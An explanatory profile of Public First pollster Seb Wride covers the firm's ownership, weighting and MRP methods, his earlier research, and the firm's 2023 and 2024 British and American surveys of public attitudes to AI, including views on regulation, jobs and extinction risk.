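# Seb Wride, pollster at Public First: career and surveys of public attitudes to AI

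## Who is Seb Wride, and what is Public First?

Seb Wride is a pollster and partner at Public First, a policy and opinion research consultancy headquartered in London. He trained in psychology and has led the firm's polling team since 2019. People who follow AI are most likely to know him from two Public First reports on public attitudes to AI, from 2023 and 2024, which he co-wrote. How far readers can rely on such surveys depends partly on who ran them, what business they were in, and how they used a few thousand online responses to estimate the views of a whole country.

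Wride's job title varies between biographies. Public First's profile of him, *Seb Wride*, gives it as Director of Polling, while two editions of the firm's staff list, *Team*, give it as "Partner, Public Opinion". Laidlaw Foundation's *Seb Wride*, a speaker biography for an event, lists him as "Partner, Director of Polling". *Seb Wride*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, describes him as a partner who leads the "Data and Polling practice". None of these biographies is dated.

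The other names on the two staff lists indicate their rough dates. Both include Neil Ross, a director who joined in 2025. One lists James Frayne, a co-founder, as chairman, and the other omits him, which fits his becoming an adviser when the firm changed ownership in March 2025. So Wride was very probably a partner by early 2025. "Director of Polling" looks like the older title, though the Laidlaw biography suggests that he held both titles for a time.

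Public First's *People*, the latest source, lists Wride as a partner leading Data and Polling. This staff list must date from 2026, because it includes a colleague who joined early that year. It also lists Adam Drummond as "Director & Head of Quantitative Research", which overlaps on paper with Wride's job, since polling is quantitative research. Perhaps Drummond runs the surveys and Wride runs the practice, but there is no biography of Drummond to confirm this. Other people's names appear on the notices of individual polls that the firm posted in the summer of 2026, but this is weak evidence that Wride's role has changed, because posting such notices seems to be a job for more junior staff.

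None of these biographies gives Wride the title "head of polling", though it would be a fair description of the work. The closest title is "head of research", which appears on Public First's *Telling Your Best Story*. That web page deserves little weight because it is unfinished, with filler Latin under one colleague's name and an "App Downloads" counter that shows zero. ITIF's biography matches Public First's word for word, so it isn't independent evidence of Wride's career. The 2019 start date and nearly everything else about Wride's position are based on Public First's own account.

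### The firm and its owners

Rachel Wolf and James Frayne founded Public First in 2016, according to Frayne's *Written evidence (FON0060)*, submitted in February 2024 to a House of Lords inquiry into the future of news. Both founders had worked in politics, mostly on the Conservative side. Wolf, the chief executive, worked on Boris Johnson's first campaign for mayor of London, advised the prime minister on education and innovation, and co-wrote the Conservative Party's 2019 election manifesto. She also founded the New Schools Network, a charity that helped the government set up free schools, which are state-funded but independent of local councils. Frayne was campaign director of North East Says No, the successful campaign against a regional assembly for north-east England, and later director of communications at the Department for Education in 2011 and 2012. He also wrote a regular column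 for the website Conservative Home.

Not all of Public First's staff share its founders' politics. Andy Harrop, a director, ran the Labour-affiliated Fabian Society from 2011 to 2024. The staff list from around early 2025 also includes a former head of research for the Labour Party, a former adviser to Keir Starmer, and a pollster who had worked for the Liberal Democrats. The firm has a commercial reason to hire from different parties, because its clients need to be heard by whichever party is in office.

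Public First's *How We Help Clients* groups the firm's services under three headings: policy and strategy, data and economics, and opinion research. A client might buy all three together. If a company wants a planning rule changed, for example, the policy staff can draft a replacement that a minister could plausibly adopt, the economists can estimate what it would be worth, and Wride's team can find out whether voters would tolerate it and which arguments for it they find convincing. The poll informs the client and, once the client publishes it, becomes part of the client's case for the change.

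Wolf has been open about this. When the firm changed hands, she said, "We founded Public First to help clients make the best possible arguments" (Bater, 2025, *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion*). A client's interest is more likely to affect which questions the pollsters ask, and which answers reach the press release, than how they count the responses. This has some bearing on AI, because Frayne declared to the Lords committee that Public First had worked for "numerous tech companies" since 2016.

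The new owner is Stonehaven Global Holdings, the parent of Stonehaven, a London consultancy in policy, advocacy and communications. The lawyers for the selling shareholders, Osborne Clarke (2025), and for the buyer, Lewis Silkin (2025), both reported the deal on 27 March 2025. The announcement on Public First's website is dated 14 May, but it describes the sale as news and a spring office opening as still to come, so it may have been written earlier and posted on that date. Neither the lawyers nor Public First published a price.

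According to Bater, the founders and management would stay. Wolf would remain chief executive and join the group's board, while Frayne would become an adviser. Public First, Stonehaven and the group's third firm, the sustainability consultancy Robertsbridge, would keep their own brands and teams, with about 150 consultants between them. Public First would also open an office in Washington that spring, and it now has one. Public First has kept its brand, but the teams seem less separate. At least two people on its 2026 staff list have biographies that say they joined Stonehaven, in 2022 and 2024, before the two companies had the same owner.

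The American side has grown through a partnership with POLITICO, the political news organisation, for which Public First runs regular polls in the United States and Britain. By the autumn of 2026, the name "PF Global" had appeared in poll credits. Political Wire's *Americans Don't Trust Polls* (2026) quotes POLITICO's description of a PF Global poll in which only 25% of Americans thought that political surveys estimate votes correctly. The initials and the existing partnership suggest that PF Global is Public First's polling business under another name, but this is an inference. Public First appears to have no connection with Public First Action, an American group that two former members of Congress set up in 2025 to campaign for AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group has several political action committees.

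### From online panel to published tables

A survey for the energy company SSE is typical of the firm's recent British polls. Public First asked 2,013 adults about electrification in an anonymous online survey between 11 and 15 June 2026 (Fung, 2026, *New Polling for SSE*). Pollsters usually find respondents for this kind of survey through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. Fung's notice does not name the panel.

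The main attraction of a panel poll is speed, and this one took five days. The older, slower method is to draw names or addresses at random. For NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* (2026), researchers picked addresses at random from the Postcode Address File, a list of UK addresses, and the fieldwork took about six weeks. A random draw gives every household on the file a known chance of selection. Nobody can calculate that chance for a panel, because its members chose to join, so a panel poll depends more on how pollsters process the answers afterwards.

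The pollster then weights the sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until it matches the population on a list of traits. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but a poll of 1,000 people has reached only 300 of them, along with 700 older people. If 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group support a policy, the raw result is 180 plus 210 supporters, or 39%. To correct for age, the pollster multiplies each younger respondent by 500/300, about 1.67, and each older one by 500/700, about 0.71. This raises measured support to 45%.

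A second trait complicates matters. Say that 40% of the country lives in the North and 60% in the South, and that the sample breaks down like this:

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 50 and over | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

After the correction for age, northerners count for 452 people out of 1,000, when they should count for 400. Scaling them down and southerners up corrects the regional totals but changes the age totals, so the under-50s now count for 513. A second correction for age leaves the North at 403, and a second correction for region leaves the under-50s at 501. The pollster repeats the corrections until the remaining error in both sets of totals is negligible. This method, which Public First used for SSE, is called raking, or iterative proportional fitting. By the end, each younger southerner in the example counts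 for about 1.8 people and each older northerner for about 0.64.

The correction has a price. The more unequal the weights, the more the result hangs on a few people's answers. A standard approximation for the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. If every weight is 1, this is simply the number of respondents. In the example it comes to about 830, so the 1,000 interviews are roughly as precise as 830 would have been from a sample that needed no correcting.

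Public First weighted the SSE poll by region, by social grade (a classification based on occupation), and by age and gender "interlocking". "Interlocking" means that the pollsters matched combined groups, such as women aged 18 to 24. Without that step, a poll could have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women.

The traits used for weighting vary from poll to poll. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026), a survey of 2,007 adults that August, used the same traits as the SSE poll. *New Polling on Andy Burnham* (Walkden, 2026), a July survey about the new prime minister, added education. *New polling for the Centre for Democracy and Technology (UK)* (Abdul-Karim, 2026), a survey about encryption, used education but not social grade. According to the notices, all of these polls have "nationally representative" weights. The phrase is accurate,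 but it covers only the listed traits. If a panel has too many graduates, and graduates think differently about the poll's subject, a headline figure weighted without education will probably lean somewhat towards their views.

Other differences are harder to correct. Weighting makes each younger respondent stand for more younger people, which assumes that those who join survey panels think like those who don't. That is probably close enough to true for many subjects, but it is a less safe assumption for questions about technology, because everyone who answers is online and comfortable filling in forms there. Weighting by age, region and social grade doesn't directly correct for that.

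Finally, the firm posts the polling tables alongside the client's report or news story. The tables give the wording of each question and the answers broken down by group, so readers can check whether a striking percentage came from a neutral question or a leading one. Readers can also read too much into the results for small groups. Even in a perfectly random sample, a result from 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, compared with about two for 2,000 people. Frayne warned the Lords committee that breakdowns "with tiny numbers" in his firm's own poll cannot be relied on.

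Public First posts tables partly because it belongs to the British Polling Council (BPC), the association of UK pollsters whose members agree to publish their questions, tables and methods. It is also a company partner of the Market Research Society, the professional body for researchers. According to Frayne's evidence, the two bodies together oversee standards in the sector. The BPC's rules mainly concern disclosure. They let outsiders find out what a pollster asked, whom it asked, when, and how it weighted the results, so that they can judge the poll for themselves. Membership does not certify that a particular poll is accurate, that its questions were fair, or that the client's summary matches the tables, and it does not make an online panel a random sample. When a notice ends by saying that Public First "abides by" the BPC's rules, as the one for SSE does, the company is promising that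 others can inspect its workings, which does not mean that anyone has done so.

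## What research and polling has Wride worked on, and for whom?

Before joining Public First, Wride completed an MPhil, a research master's degree, in psychological research, according to the firm's profile of him. The profile doesn't give the university or year. His speaker biography from the Laidlaw Foundation adds only that he had done academic research on personality and musical taste. Neither source mentions a first degree or an earlier job.

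### Musical taste and personality

Greenberg, Wride and colleagues studied whether personality and musical taste go together in the same way around the world. Their paper, *Universals and variations in musical preferences*, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in February 2022, about three years after Wride started at Public First. Wride is the second of six authors. David Greenberg, a psychologist, led the project, and public accounts don't show which parts of it were Wride's.

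The paper combines two studies. In the first, 284,935 people in 53 countries rated how much they liked different genres of music. In the second, 71,714 people in 36 countries reacted to audio clips, which avoids the problem that two people rating "pop" may have different music in mind. The first study covered 23 genres, and the clips in the second came from 16 genres and subgenres, according to the University of Cambridge's *Musical preferences unite personalities across the globe*. Both groups also answered questions about the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The first group took the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has only two questions for each trait.

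People who like punk tend to like heavy metal too, and researchers can use clusters like this to infer a smaller number of underlying tastes. Greenberg and colleagues found the same five across countries: mellow, unpretentious (country music, for example), sophisticated (classical and jazz), intense (punk and metal) and contemporary (rap and electronica). They then compared these with the personality scores. Extraverts tended to prefer contemporary music. Open people liked sophisticated music and most of the other styles as well. Agreeable people leaned towards mellow and unpretentious music, while conscientious people liked unpretentious music and disliked intense music. Neurotic people preferred intense music on average, which surprised Greenberg, who had expected them to choose either sad or cheerful music.

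The abstract and the university's account give the direction of these correlations but not their size, which can't be inferred from the large sample. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in the first study a correlation of 0.004 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance while explaining less than 0.002% of the variation between people. A link can therefore be real and present in every country but still be useless for predicting what any one person listens to. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported that the link between extraversion and contemporary music was strongest in Brazil and weaker in China.

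The participants were volunteers who came through Greenberg's own website and were disproportionately American, and the music was all Western, as Allen pointed out in *Does Your Personality Define What Kind of Music You Like?*. These limits matter less for a correlation than they would for a poll. A poll has to get a level right, such as the share of people who support a policy, but a correlation can still hold in a lopsided sample if the trait and the taste go together among volunteers much as they do among everyone else. The claim of universality looks more doubtful, since people who seek out a website about Western music may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

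### Public support for research funding

Wride's best-documented poll is an early one, reported in *Campaigns, Advocacy and R&D* (Wride, Munnelly and colleagues, March 2020). The paper describes what the British public thought about research and development (R&D) and what sort of campaign might persuade people to spend more on it. The clients were the Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds health research, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for science on behalf of universities, companies and charities. Wride is the first author and the contact for questions about the poll.

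The team held four focus groups in Watford and Derby, with 32 people in total, and used them to help write the questions. They then polled 2,018 UK adults between 6 and 11 March. One long list of statements included the instruction "Select Don't Know", presumably to catch people who were clicking without reading. The pollsters also asked which public campaigns people had heard of, and included two that did not exist. Some real campaigns scored no higher than the fake ones, so a low score is little evidence that people had heard of a campaign. For Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, the figure was 57%.

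People also overestimated their knowledge of R&D. Some 72% were certain they knew what it was, or thought they did, but only 13% could pick out every example from a list. Most recognised clinical trials as R&D, but fewer than half realised that taste-testing a new mayonnaise counts.

To find out whom the public listens to, the pollsters invented a campaign for a British-led base on Mars and asked whether various endorsements and attacks would make people more or less likely to support it. A think tank's report that the project would make everyone £4,000 a year better off did best, with 47% saying it would make them more likely to support the idea. The figure was 34% for the government's chief scientific adviser, whose argument was about scientific discovery. Wride and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because each messenger came with a different argument. An extra £4,000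 a year is a good argument whoever makes it, and most participants in the focus groups did not know what a think tank was. People were also predicting their own reactions to a scheme they had only just heard of, and hardly anyone in the focus groups could take Mars seriously.

The report also contains a simple segmentation of the public by attitude to research. Respondents divided imaginary budgets in five policy areas between staff, infrastructure and research. The pollsters averaged the share each person gave to research and classed roughly the top 8% as enthusiasts and the bottom 8% as sceptics. The 168 enthusiasts gave research 55% of the money on average, and the 149 sceptics gave it 18%. Of the enthusiasts, 68% wanted the government to spend more on scientific research, against 42% of the sceptics. That gap is too wide to be chance. The pollsters also discuss several differences of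 less than about ten percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups this small, including one in social media use (37% against 29%). They described the segmentation as an early finding that needed more work.

Covid-19 was spreading during the poll, which may have helped make medical research the public's top priority, with 57% choosing it among their top three areas. Only 7% chose research into AI "to make computers 'smarter'".

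CaSE returned for a much larger study, which CaSE (2023) describes as four polls and 14 focus groups over almost a year, including a poll of 8,000 people in July 2022. Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *CaSE's Discovery Decade study of public opinion on R&D* puts the total number polled at 18,000 and names Public First as the research agency. In CaSE's *Public Attitudes to R&D and Governments and Politicians* (2023), a briefing from the project, 70% of people said it was important for governments to invest in R&D, and 79% wanted the UK to train more scientists and innovators. In a later survey, covered in The Engineer's *Make research funding a priority ahead of general election poll says*, 58% of 2,050 people said research funding should be a high or top priority for political parties. These accounts credit the firm and not Wride, although he was running its polling team throughout.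 CaSE has since used at least one other pollster, Icaro, according to Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn't extend to science or universities* (2026).

### Net zero and the six kinds of energy customer

Public First's biography of Wride also lists several projects on net zero, the UK's legal target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to a net total of zero by 2050. They included "building new segmentations based on environmental attitudes". The segmentation in NESO's *Empowering climate action* (2021) fits this description well. Public First did the research for NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system and was then called National Grid ESO. The report credits the firm rather than Wride, so his involvement is an inference from the subject and date.

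The pollsters surveyed 4,211 people in Britain in August 2021 and held 12 focus groups. The project was more ambitious than the one for Wellcome and CaSE, which had ranked people on a single measure. The pollsters asked how serious people thought climate change was, whether they saw green choices as expensive or a fad, what would encourage them to do more, and whose job it was to act. They then grouped people whose answers were alike. Analysts usually do this by treating each person's answers as a point in a space with many dimensions and looking for clusters. The clusters have blurred edges, and the analyst has some say in how many to draw. Public First settled on six, with names such as "Climate Worriers", "Busy Convenience-seekers" and "Disengaged Cynics", and advised the client to concentrate on the three most engaged groups, which made up 56% of the population.

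The research found that 71% of people thought UK emissions had gone up over 30 years, when they had fallen by about half. Age mattered much less than expected. Among people aged 18 to 24, 28% put climate change among the country's top three issues, compared with 33% of the over-65s. The most anxious of the six segments was also the oldest.

Younger people were still slightly more likely to regard the threat as severe, and the pollsters used regression, a method for separating the effects of several traits, to compare this with the effect of education. They concluded that not having a degree had the same effect as "100 years of aging". The figure comes from dividing one estimated effect by another:

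$$\frac{\text{effect of having no degree}}{\text{effect of being one year older}} \approx 100$$

The number is so large mainly because the effect in its denominator is so small. The underlying gap is moderate, with 77% of graduates and 66% of everyone else thinking climate change was the most serious issue or one of the most serious.

Awareness was again lower in the focus groups than in the poll. In the survey, 72% of people said they had definitely or possibly heard of net zero, but very few people in the focus groups had. This kind of overclaiming, which the fake campaigns had also revealed the year before, is a good reason to treat any poll's "have you heard of" figures as upper limits.

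### Polls for think tanks and the press

Wride's name appears on the notices for several shorter political polls, so he was probably involved in them, though he may not have designed them.

In *New Public First polling for Onward*, Wride announced a poll for Onward, a centre-right think tank, about climate change and a Conservative Party leadership election. It appears to be the survey of 6,500 adults that Keating covered in *Poll* for the website BusinessGreen. The article's headline finding was that a new leader who dropped the net zero target could risk losing the next general election.

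Onward wanted more from the data than national percentages, and Wride's notice thanks another company, Electoral Calculus, for the modelling. The technique was multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, which pollsters often use to estimate opinion in individual constituencies. Spread over some 650 constituencies, 6,500 people come to about ten in each, far too few to analyse separately. So the modeller first uses the whole sample to estimate how opinion varies with traits such as age, education and past vote, and with the kind of place people live in. The second step is to apply those estimates to the actual population of each constituency:

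$$\hat{\theta}_c = \frac{\sum_j N_{jc}\,\hat{\theta}_{jc}}{\sum_j N_{jc}}$$

Here $N_{jc}$ is the number of people of type $j$ in constituency $c$, and $\hat{\theta}_{jc}$ is the model's estimate of the share of them who hold the view. If a seat has 30,000 graduates and 40,000 non-graduates, and the model's estimates of support for a policy are 60% and 45% respectively, the estimate for the seat is 36,000 supporters out of 70,000, or about 51%. The pollster can produce this estimate without interviewing anyone there. MRP is good for estimating local opinion from interviews conducted elsewhere, but it can't make up for a poor question or show whether people know how they would vote in circumstances that haven't arisen.

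Two more notices by Wride concern More in Common, an organisation that studies social division. *Public First polling for More in Common* links to a poll that featured in the Telegraph, and *More in Common cost of living* links to one that featured in POLITICO. Both notices also link to the full tables.

Wride's colleague Walkden announced the firm's later polls for POLITICO itself. Walkden (2025), in *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*, announced a survey of American adults about tariffs and international trade. In February 2026 Walkden posted the results of another, of 2,042 UK adults, and more followed that summer. Wride may well have overseen these polls, but the notices do not mention him.

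Less is known about Wride's research on the pandemic and mental health than about his other research. His biography mentions it in a single phrase, with no client, date or title.

### Do clients get the polls they pay for?

Nearly all of these clients wanted a particular outcome. CaSE wanted more money for science, and National Grid ESO wanted customers to change how they used energy. The same is true of the firm's recent clients. Public First's *Polling tables* lists surveys for the insurers' trade body, the ABI, and for Tools for Humanity, a technology company. *The Parent Voice Project launches with the biggest ever poll of parents*, also from Public First, appears beside notices of data protection polling for the Startup Coalition and polling for the payments company Block. An obvious objection to this work is that such organisations pay for polls that suit them.

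A single honest questionnaire can produce findings that support opposing arguments. In Wride's 2020 survey, 72% of people were proud of Britain's scientific discoveries, a figure that a science lobby could use in a press release. But only 19% put research among their top three priorities for government investment, and people were evenly split on whether the country already spends too much on research "rather than solving issues that matter now". The pride question involves no trade-off, while the priorities question makes people choose between research and the NHS. Explanations can also affect results. In the net zero survey, 73% of people supported the government's plans once the pollsters had explained them, but only 40% had definitely heard of the legal target beforehand. The 73% is an estimate of what an informed public would think, and it depends on who explains the plans.

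The usual reply is that Public First publishes its tables, which is a fairly good answer to doubts about question wording. The 2020 report also printed the full questionnaire, the makeup of the sample before and after weighting, and both flattering and unflattering results. CaSE made the data from its larger study public. This openness was partly self-interested, because campaigners who want to change minds need to know what people really think, and a poll full of easy questions would have told them less.

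Disclosure does less to protect against selective publication, because readers can check the polls that clients publish but can't tell how many others a client paid for and kept private. Clients may also have some control over timing. The survey that Abdul-Karim posted for the Centre for Democracy and Technology on 27 August 2026 had finished in April. People in Westminster were still discussing the issue that autumn, when PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026) argued that polling needs transparency. It makes sense for readers to trust the percentages in a commissioned poll more than the choice of subject, and to look for a question that made respondents accept a trade-off.

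### The Cabinet Office contract

Public First's most controversial client was the government. On 5 June 2020 Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, awarded the firm a contract for focus groups and communications support. The work related to public messaging about Covid-19, according to Bevan Brittan's *Procurement public law principles and standing in public procurement decisions* (2022). No other firm could compete for the contract. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser and a friend of Public First's owners, had recommended the firm. Markson (2022) reported in *Cabinet Office wins court appeal over contract awarded to Cummings-linked firm* that the government paid more than half a million pounds.

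The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, challenged the award. It argued that the emergency did not justify skipping a competition, that six months was too long for an emergency contract, and that the decision showed "apparent bias". A claimant can prove apparent bias by showing that a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, without having to show that the minister actually favoured a friend.

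On 9 June 2021 the High Court rejected the first two arguments and accepted the third. Mrs Justice O'Farrell held that the award was unlawful, according to both Monckton Chambers (2021), whose barristers acted for the minister, and *Jason Coppel KC and Patrick Halliday succeed in Good Law Project challenge* from 11KBW, whose barristers acted for the other side. Monckton Chambers' *Case Note Good Law Project v Cabinet Office* (2022) reports that she ruled this way because the minister had considered no other agency and had kept no record of objective reasons for choosing this one. She found that the personal connections alone did not create apparent bias.

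The minister appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding of unlawfulness. Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal* (2022) reported that the judges had found no apparent bias and had rejected the Good Law Project's attempt to revive its other two arguments. Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice, noted that no potential competitor had ever complained about the award. According to Local Government Lawyer, he called the High Court's ruling unprecedented because the claimant had no interest in the contract. The Good Law Project said it planned to go to the Supreme Court.

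No source connects Wride with the contract. The dispute was about how a minister chose the firm, and neither court had to consider the quality of the firm's research.

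## How did Wride come to survey attitudes to AI, and what did the surveys find?

Wride had led Public First's polling team for about four years when the firm surveyed the British and American publics about AI in March 2023. It isn't clear whose idea the survey was. Wride doesn't seem to have explained an interest in AI in any signed article or interview, and Public First's biography of him doesn't mention the subject.

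Public First had already asked about AI in February 2022, when it polled 2,011 UK adults about future technology (Public First, 2022). The published tables list Wride as the contact for questions. Respondents saw a list of 14 possible developments, such as flying cars and a cure for cancer. 14% said that as children or teenagers they had thought AI would reach a human level of intelligence in their lifetime. In 2022, 22% thought so, compared with 14% for a cure for cancer and 39% for self-driving cars. Another 20% thought human-level AI unlikely even within a century. Age made little difference. Among the over-65s, 23% expected human-level AI in their lifetime, so they either thought it was coming quite soon or didn't take "lifetime" literally.

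A year later, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, Public First ran a survey devoted to AI. Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) reported the British results in *What does the public think about AI?*, and Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) published an American report under the same title, with Jude Wilson as a fourth author. They said they ran the survey because AI had recently become useful enough to matter to the economy. Neither report names a client, so Public First may have paid for the work itself.

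Jonathan Dupont is the first author of both reports and Wride is the second. As head of the polling team, Wride probably had a large part in the survey, but it is harder to tell which opinions in the text are Wride's. The British report includes a warning that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems pursue only the goals that people intend. That report has three authors, so the warning isn't evidence of what Wride in particular thinks about AI risk.

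### A personality test and a made-up word

The American questionnaire was long, with 164 tables of results, and it began with personality. Public First asked people how far they agreed that they were "extraverted, enthusiastic", "critical, quarrelsome" and so on, through ten pairs of adjectives. The tables don't name the test, but the pairs match those of the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which Wride's co-authors on the musical preferences study had also used. The two items for each trait point in opposite directions. With answers running from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), the usual score for extraversion is

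$$E = \frac{x_{\text{extraverted}} + (8 - x_{\text{reserved}})}{2}$$

Someone who agrees strongly with everything gets (7 + 1)/2, or 4, the middle of the scale, so a habit of saying yes doesn't look like extraversion. This was useful in the American sample, where 49% agreed at least a little that they were extraverted and enthusiastic, and 65% agreed that they were reserved and quiet. At least 14% must have agreed with both.

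Wride may have suggested the test because he trained in psychology, but it is short and widely used, so any of the authors could have suggested it. They didn't use the answers in either report.

The pollsters also asked how familiar people were with AI, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha", apparently a word invented to catch people who claim to know everything. Wride's 2020 survey on research funding had included fake campaigns for the same purpose. Other parts of the questionnaire show signs of haste. One question asked Americans whether their government should spend more on "public services like the NHS", which is Britain's health service.

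### What people said in 2023

Public First surveyed 2,003 UK adults between 8 and 14 March and 2,052 US adults between 8 and 19 March. Murphy (2023) released the tables for both countries on 30 March in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Supported a new AI regulator | 62% | 50% |
| Expected AI to increase unemployment | 64% | 53% |
| Named AI takeover as an important risk | 29% | 30% |
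| Saw a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of civilisation within 50 years | 20% | 28% |
| Put the risk of extinction from AI within 100 years at 10% or more | 21% | 19% |
| The same, leaving out people with no opinion | 27% | 26% |

The proposed British regulator would resemble the agency that licenses medicines. Dupont and colleagues found majority support for it in every group they examined, including people who were optimistic about technology and people who weren't. Respondents were much less keen on stopping AI, with only 20% saying a ban on new research was a good idea and 42% wanting the government to spend more on it.

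The American survey asked people to choose up to three of "the most important potential risks from advanced AI", and the British question was probably the same. So 29% is the share of people who put an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation among their top three risks, not the share who expected it to happen. In the same question, 49% chose unemployment and 39% chose military robots.

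The 20% comes from another question, in which people ticked the dangers on a list that they thought posed a real risk of causing a breakdown in civilisation. AI came last, behind war, terrorism, climate change and an asteroid strike. When the pollsters asked how worried people were, more were worried about AI than about an asteroid strike. AI worried 49% of British adults, compared with 83% for a major international war.

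People's ideas of what AI was like varied widely. The typical British respondent expected an AI as smart as a human in the 2030s, but 21% thought one already existed. Nearly half thought an AI would need to feel emotions to count as that smart. Only 5% believed the most advanced AI could feel pain, compared with 70% for a goldfish and 64% for an ant. If an AI could feel pain as humans do, 30% would treat it as an equal, compared with only 16% if it were as intelligent as a human.

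Dupont and colleagues seem to have adapted the American write-up from the British one without updating every number. The summary gives the share of Americans who wanted to ban AI tools from exams as 63%, the same as the British figure, but the body of the report gives 55%. The typical forecast for human-level AI is in the 2020s in the summary and the 2030s in the body. They also report majority support for a regulator in every demographic group, which is all but impossible when support in the whole sample is 50%. These drafting mistakes don't show that anything was wrong with the interviews, but the tables are a safer source for American figures than the text.

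### One question, two answers about extinction

The extinction question, in the American version, asked people how likely they thought it was that an advanced AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years. In the British report, 21% of people in the summary put the risk at 10% or more, but in the body the figure is 27%. The second figure covers only "those who expressed an opinion". If $a$ is the share of the sample who gave an answer, then

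$$0.27 \times a = 0.21, \qquad a \approx 0.78$$

So about 78% of people answered and 22% had no opinion. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share who answered could be from about 75% to 81%. The same calculation for the United States gives 73%. The American summary describes its 19% as "just over a quarter", which fits the 26% in the body, so someone probably changed the number to the whole-sample figure without changing the description.

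The 21% is the better figure to quote for British adults. Quoting 27% means assuming that undecided people would have split the same way as everyone else, and there is no particular reason to think so. Many of them may have found the question impossible to answer.

About half of those who gave an opinion put the risk below 1%. Only 12% of this group gave as a reason that nobody would develop advanced AI within a hundred years, while 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first.

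The order of the questions may have pushed the estimates up. In the American tables, the extinction question comes second to last, after questions about robotic soldiers, a swarm of drones assassinating someone, and the risks of advanced AI. A person who has just spent several minutes thinking about these topics may well give a higher number than someone who hasn't. No comparison group answered the extinction question first, so nobody can measure the effect.

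### The 2024 survey and its sponsor

For the next round, Public First worked with the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF. That is probably why ITIF's website has a profile of Wride. The firm ran four polls across the two countries. The British report covers over 2,000 adults, interviewed before the prime minister called that year's general election.

The British report has two editions. Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024) published a PDF in June, again called *What does the public think about AI?*, with Wride as the last of five authors. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) followed in July with a web edition, in which Wride is fourth and Vinous Ali replaces Michela Arena. Some figures differ slightly between them. For instance, the share of the public who are optimistic about technology is 56% in the June edition and 53% in the July edition. The web edition also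 quotes a 45-year-old man who says that "The United States needs to be the #1 leader in AI", which is an unexpected answer in a British poll.

On the new questions about superintelligence, Dupont and colleagues reported that 21% of UK adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, 51% thought it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. Some 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were aiming for it. If someone did build one, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons, 38% thought it would try to destroy human civilisation and 27% expected radically faster economic growth. On the pace of development, 10% wanted to speed up, 35% to carry on as before and 40% to slow down.

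Respondents could say that each policy on a list was right for now, might be needed later, or was a bad idea. Only 17% wanted to ban new AI research now, and 40% called a ban a bad idea. It was the only policy with more opponents than immediate supporters. By contrast, 76% wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content now, and 70% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm.

Near the end, the pollsters asked people to choose between two national strategies. One was to stay at the technological frontier by building new systems rapidly, which 39% chose. The other was to develop AI "responsibly", even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead, and 43% chose that. The rest didn't know. For two answers to the same question, the standard error of the gap between them is

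$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

With shares of 43% and 39% in a sample of 2,000 people, the standard error of the gap is about two percentage points, so the margin of error is about four points, as large as the gap itself. Weighting widens the margin a little, so the result is best treated as a tie.

The tie is hard to interpret because one option invoked responsibility, which few people are against, and the other invoked the prospect of China leading, which few British people want. Someone who chose the frontier option may have wanted faster AI or may just have been worried about China.

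ITIF says its mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation", so it has an obvious interest in the public appearing relaxed about AI. It announced the survey under the headline *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*. The headline is defensible for society as a whole, since 39% thought AI would make things better and 31% worse. But ITIF began the release by saying British people were "more likely than not" to expect AI to improve things for them personally, when 29% expected that, 18% expected the opposite, and 40% expected no effect. In the foreword, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation welcomes the finding that a majority are optimistic about the impact of "the technology", meaning AI, but the majority in the report was optimistic about technology in general.

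The sponsor seems to have had little influence beyond that. The survey includes the findings on superintelligence, liability and slowing down, none of which helps a campaign for faster innovation, and ITIF put several of them in its release. The release quotes Bhatti and Amy Price, Public First's director for technology policy, but not Wride.

### Did fear of extinction rise?

In 2024, 24% of UK adults thought there was more than a 10% chance of extinction within a hundred years. The 2023 figure was 21%, but the two are not directly comparable because the pollsters had changed the question. In 2023 it was about "an advanced AI", and in 2024 about a superintelligence, which people had just been invited to consider as something that might seek to destroy them. The threshold also changed, from at least 10% to more than 10%. The first change would tend to raise the figure and the second to lower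 it, and neither effect can be separated from a real change of opinion. The body of the 2023 report also contains a figure of 27%, and comparing the 2024 result with that would misleadingly suggest that fear had fallen.

With two random samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points, so a gap of three points might just pass a statistical test. But even if the gap weren't due to chance, it could easily be due to the wording.

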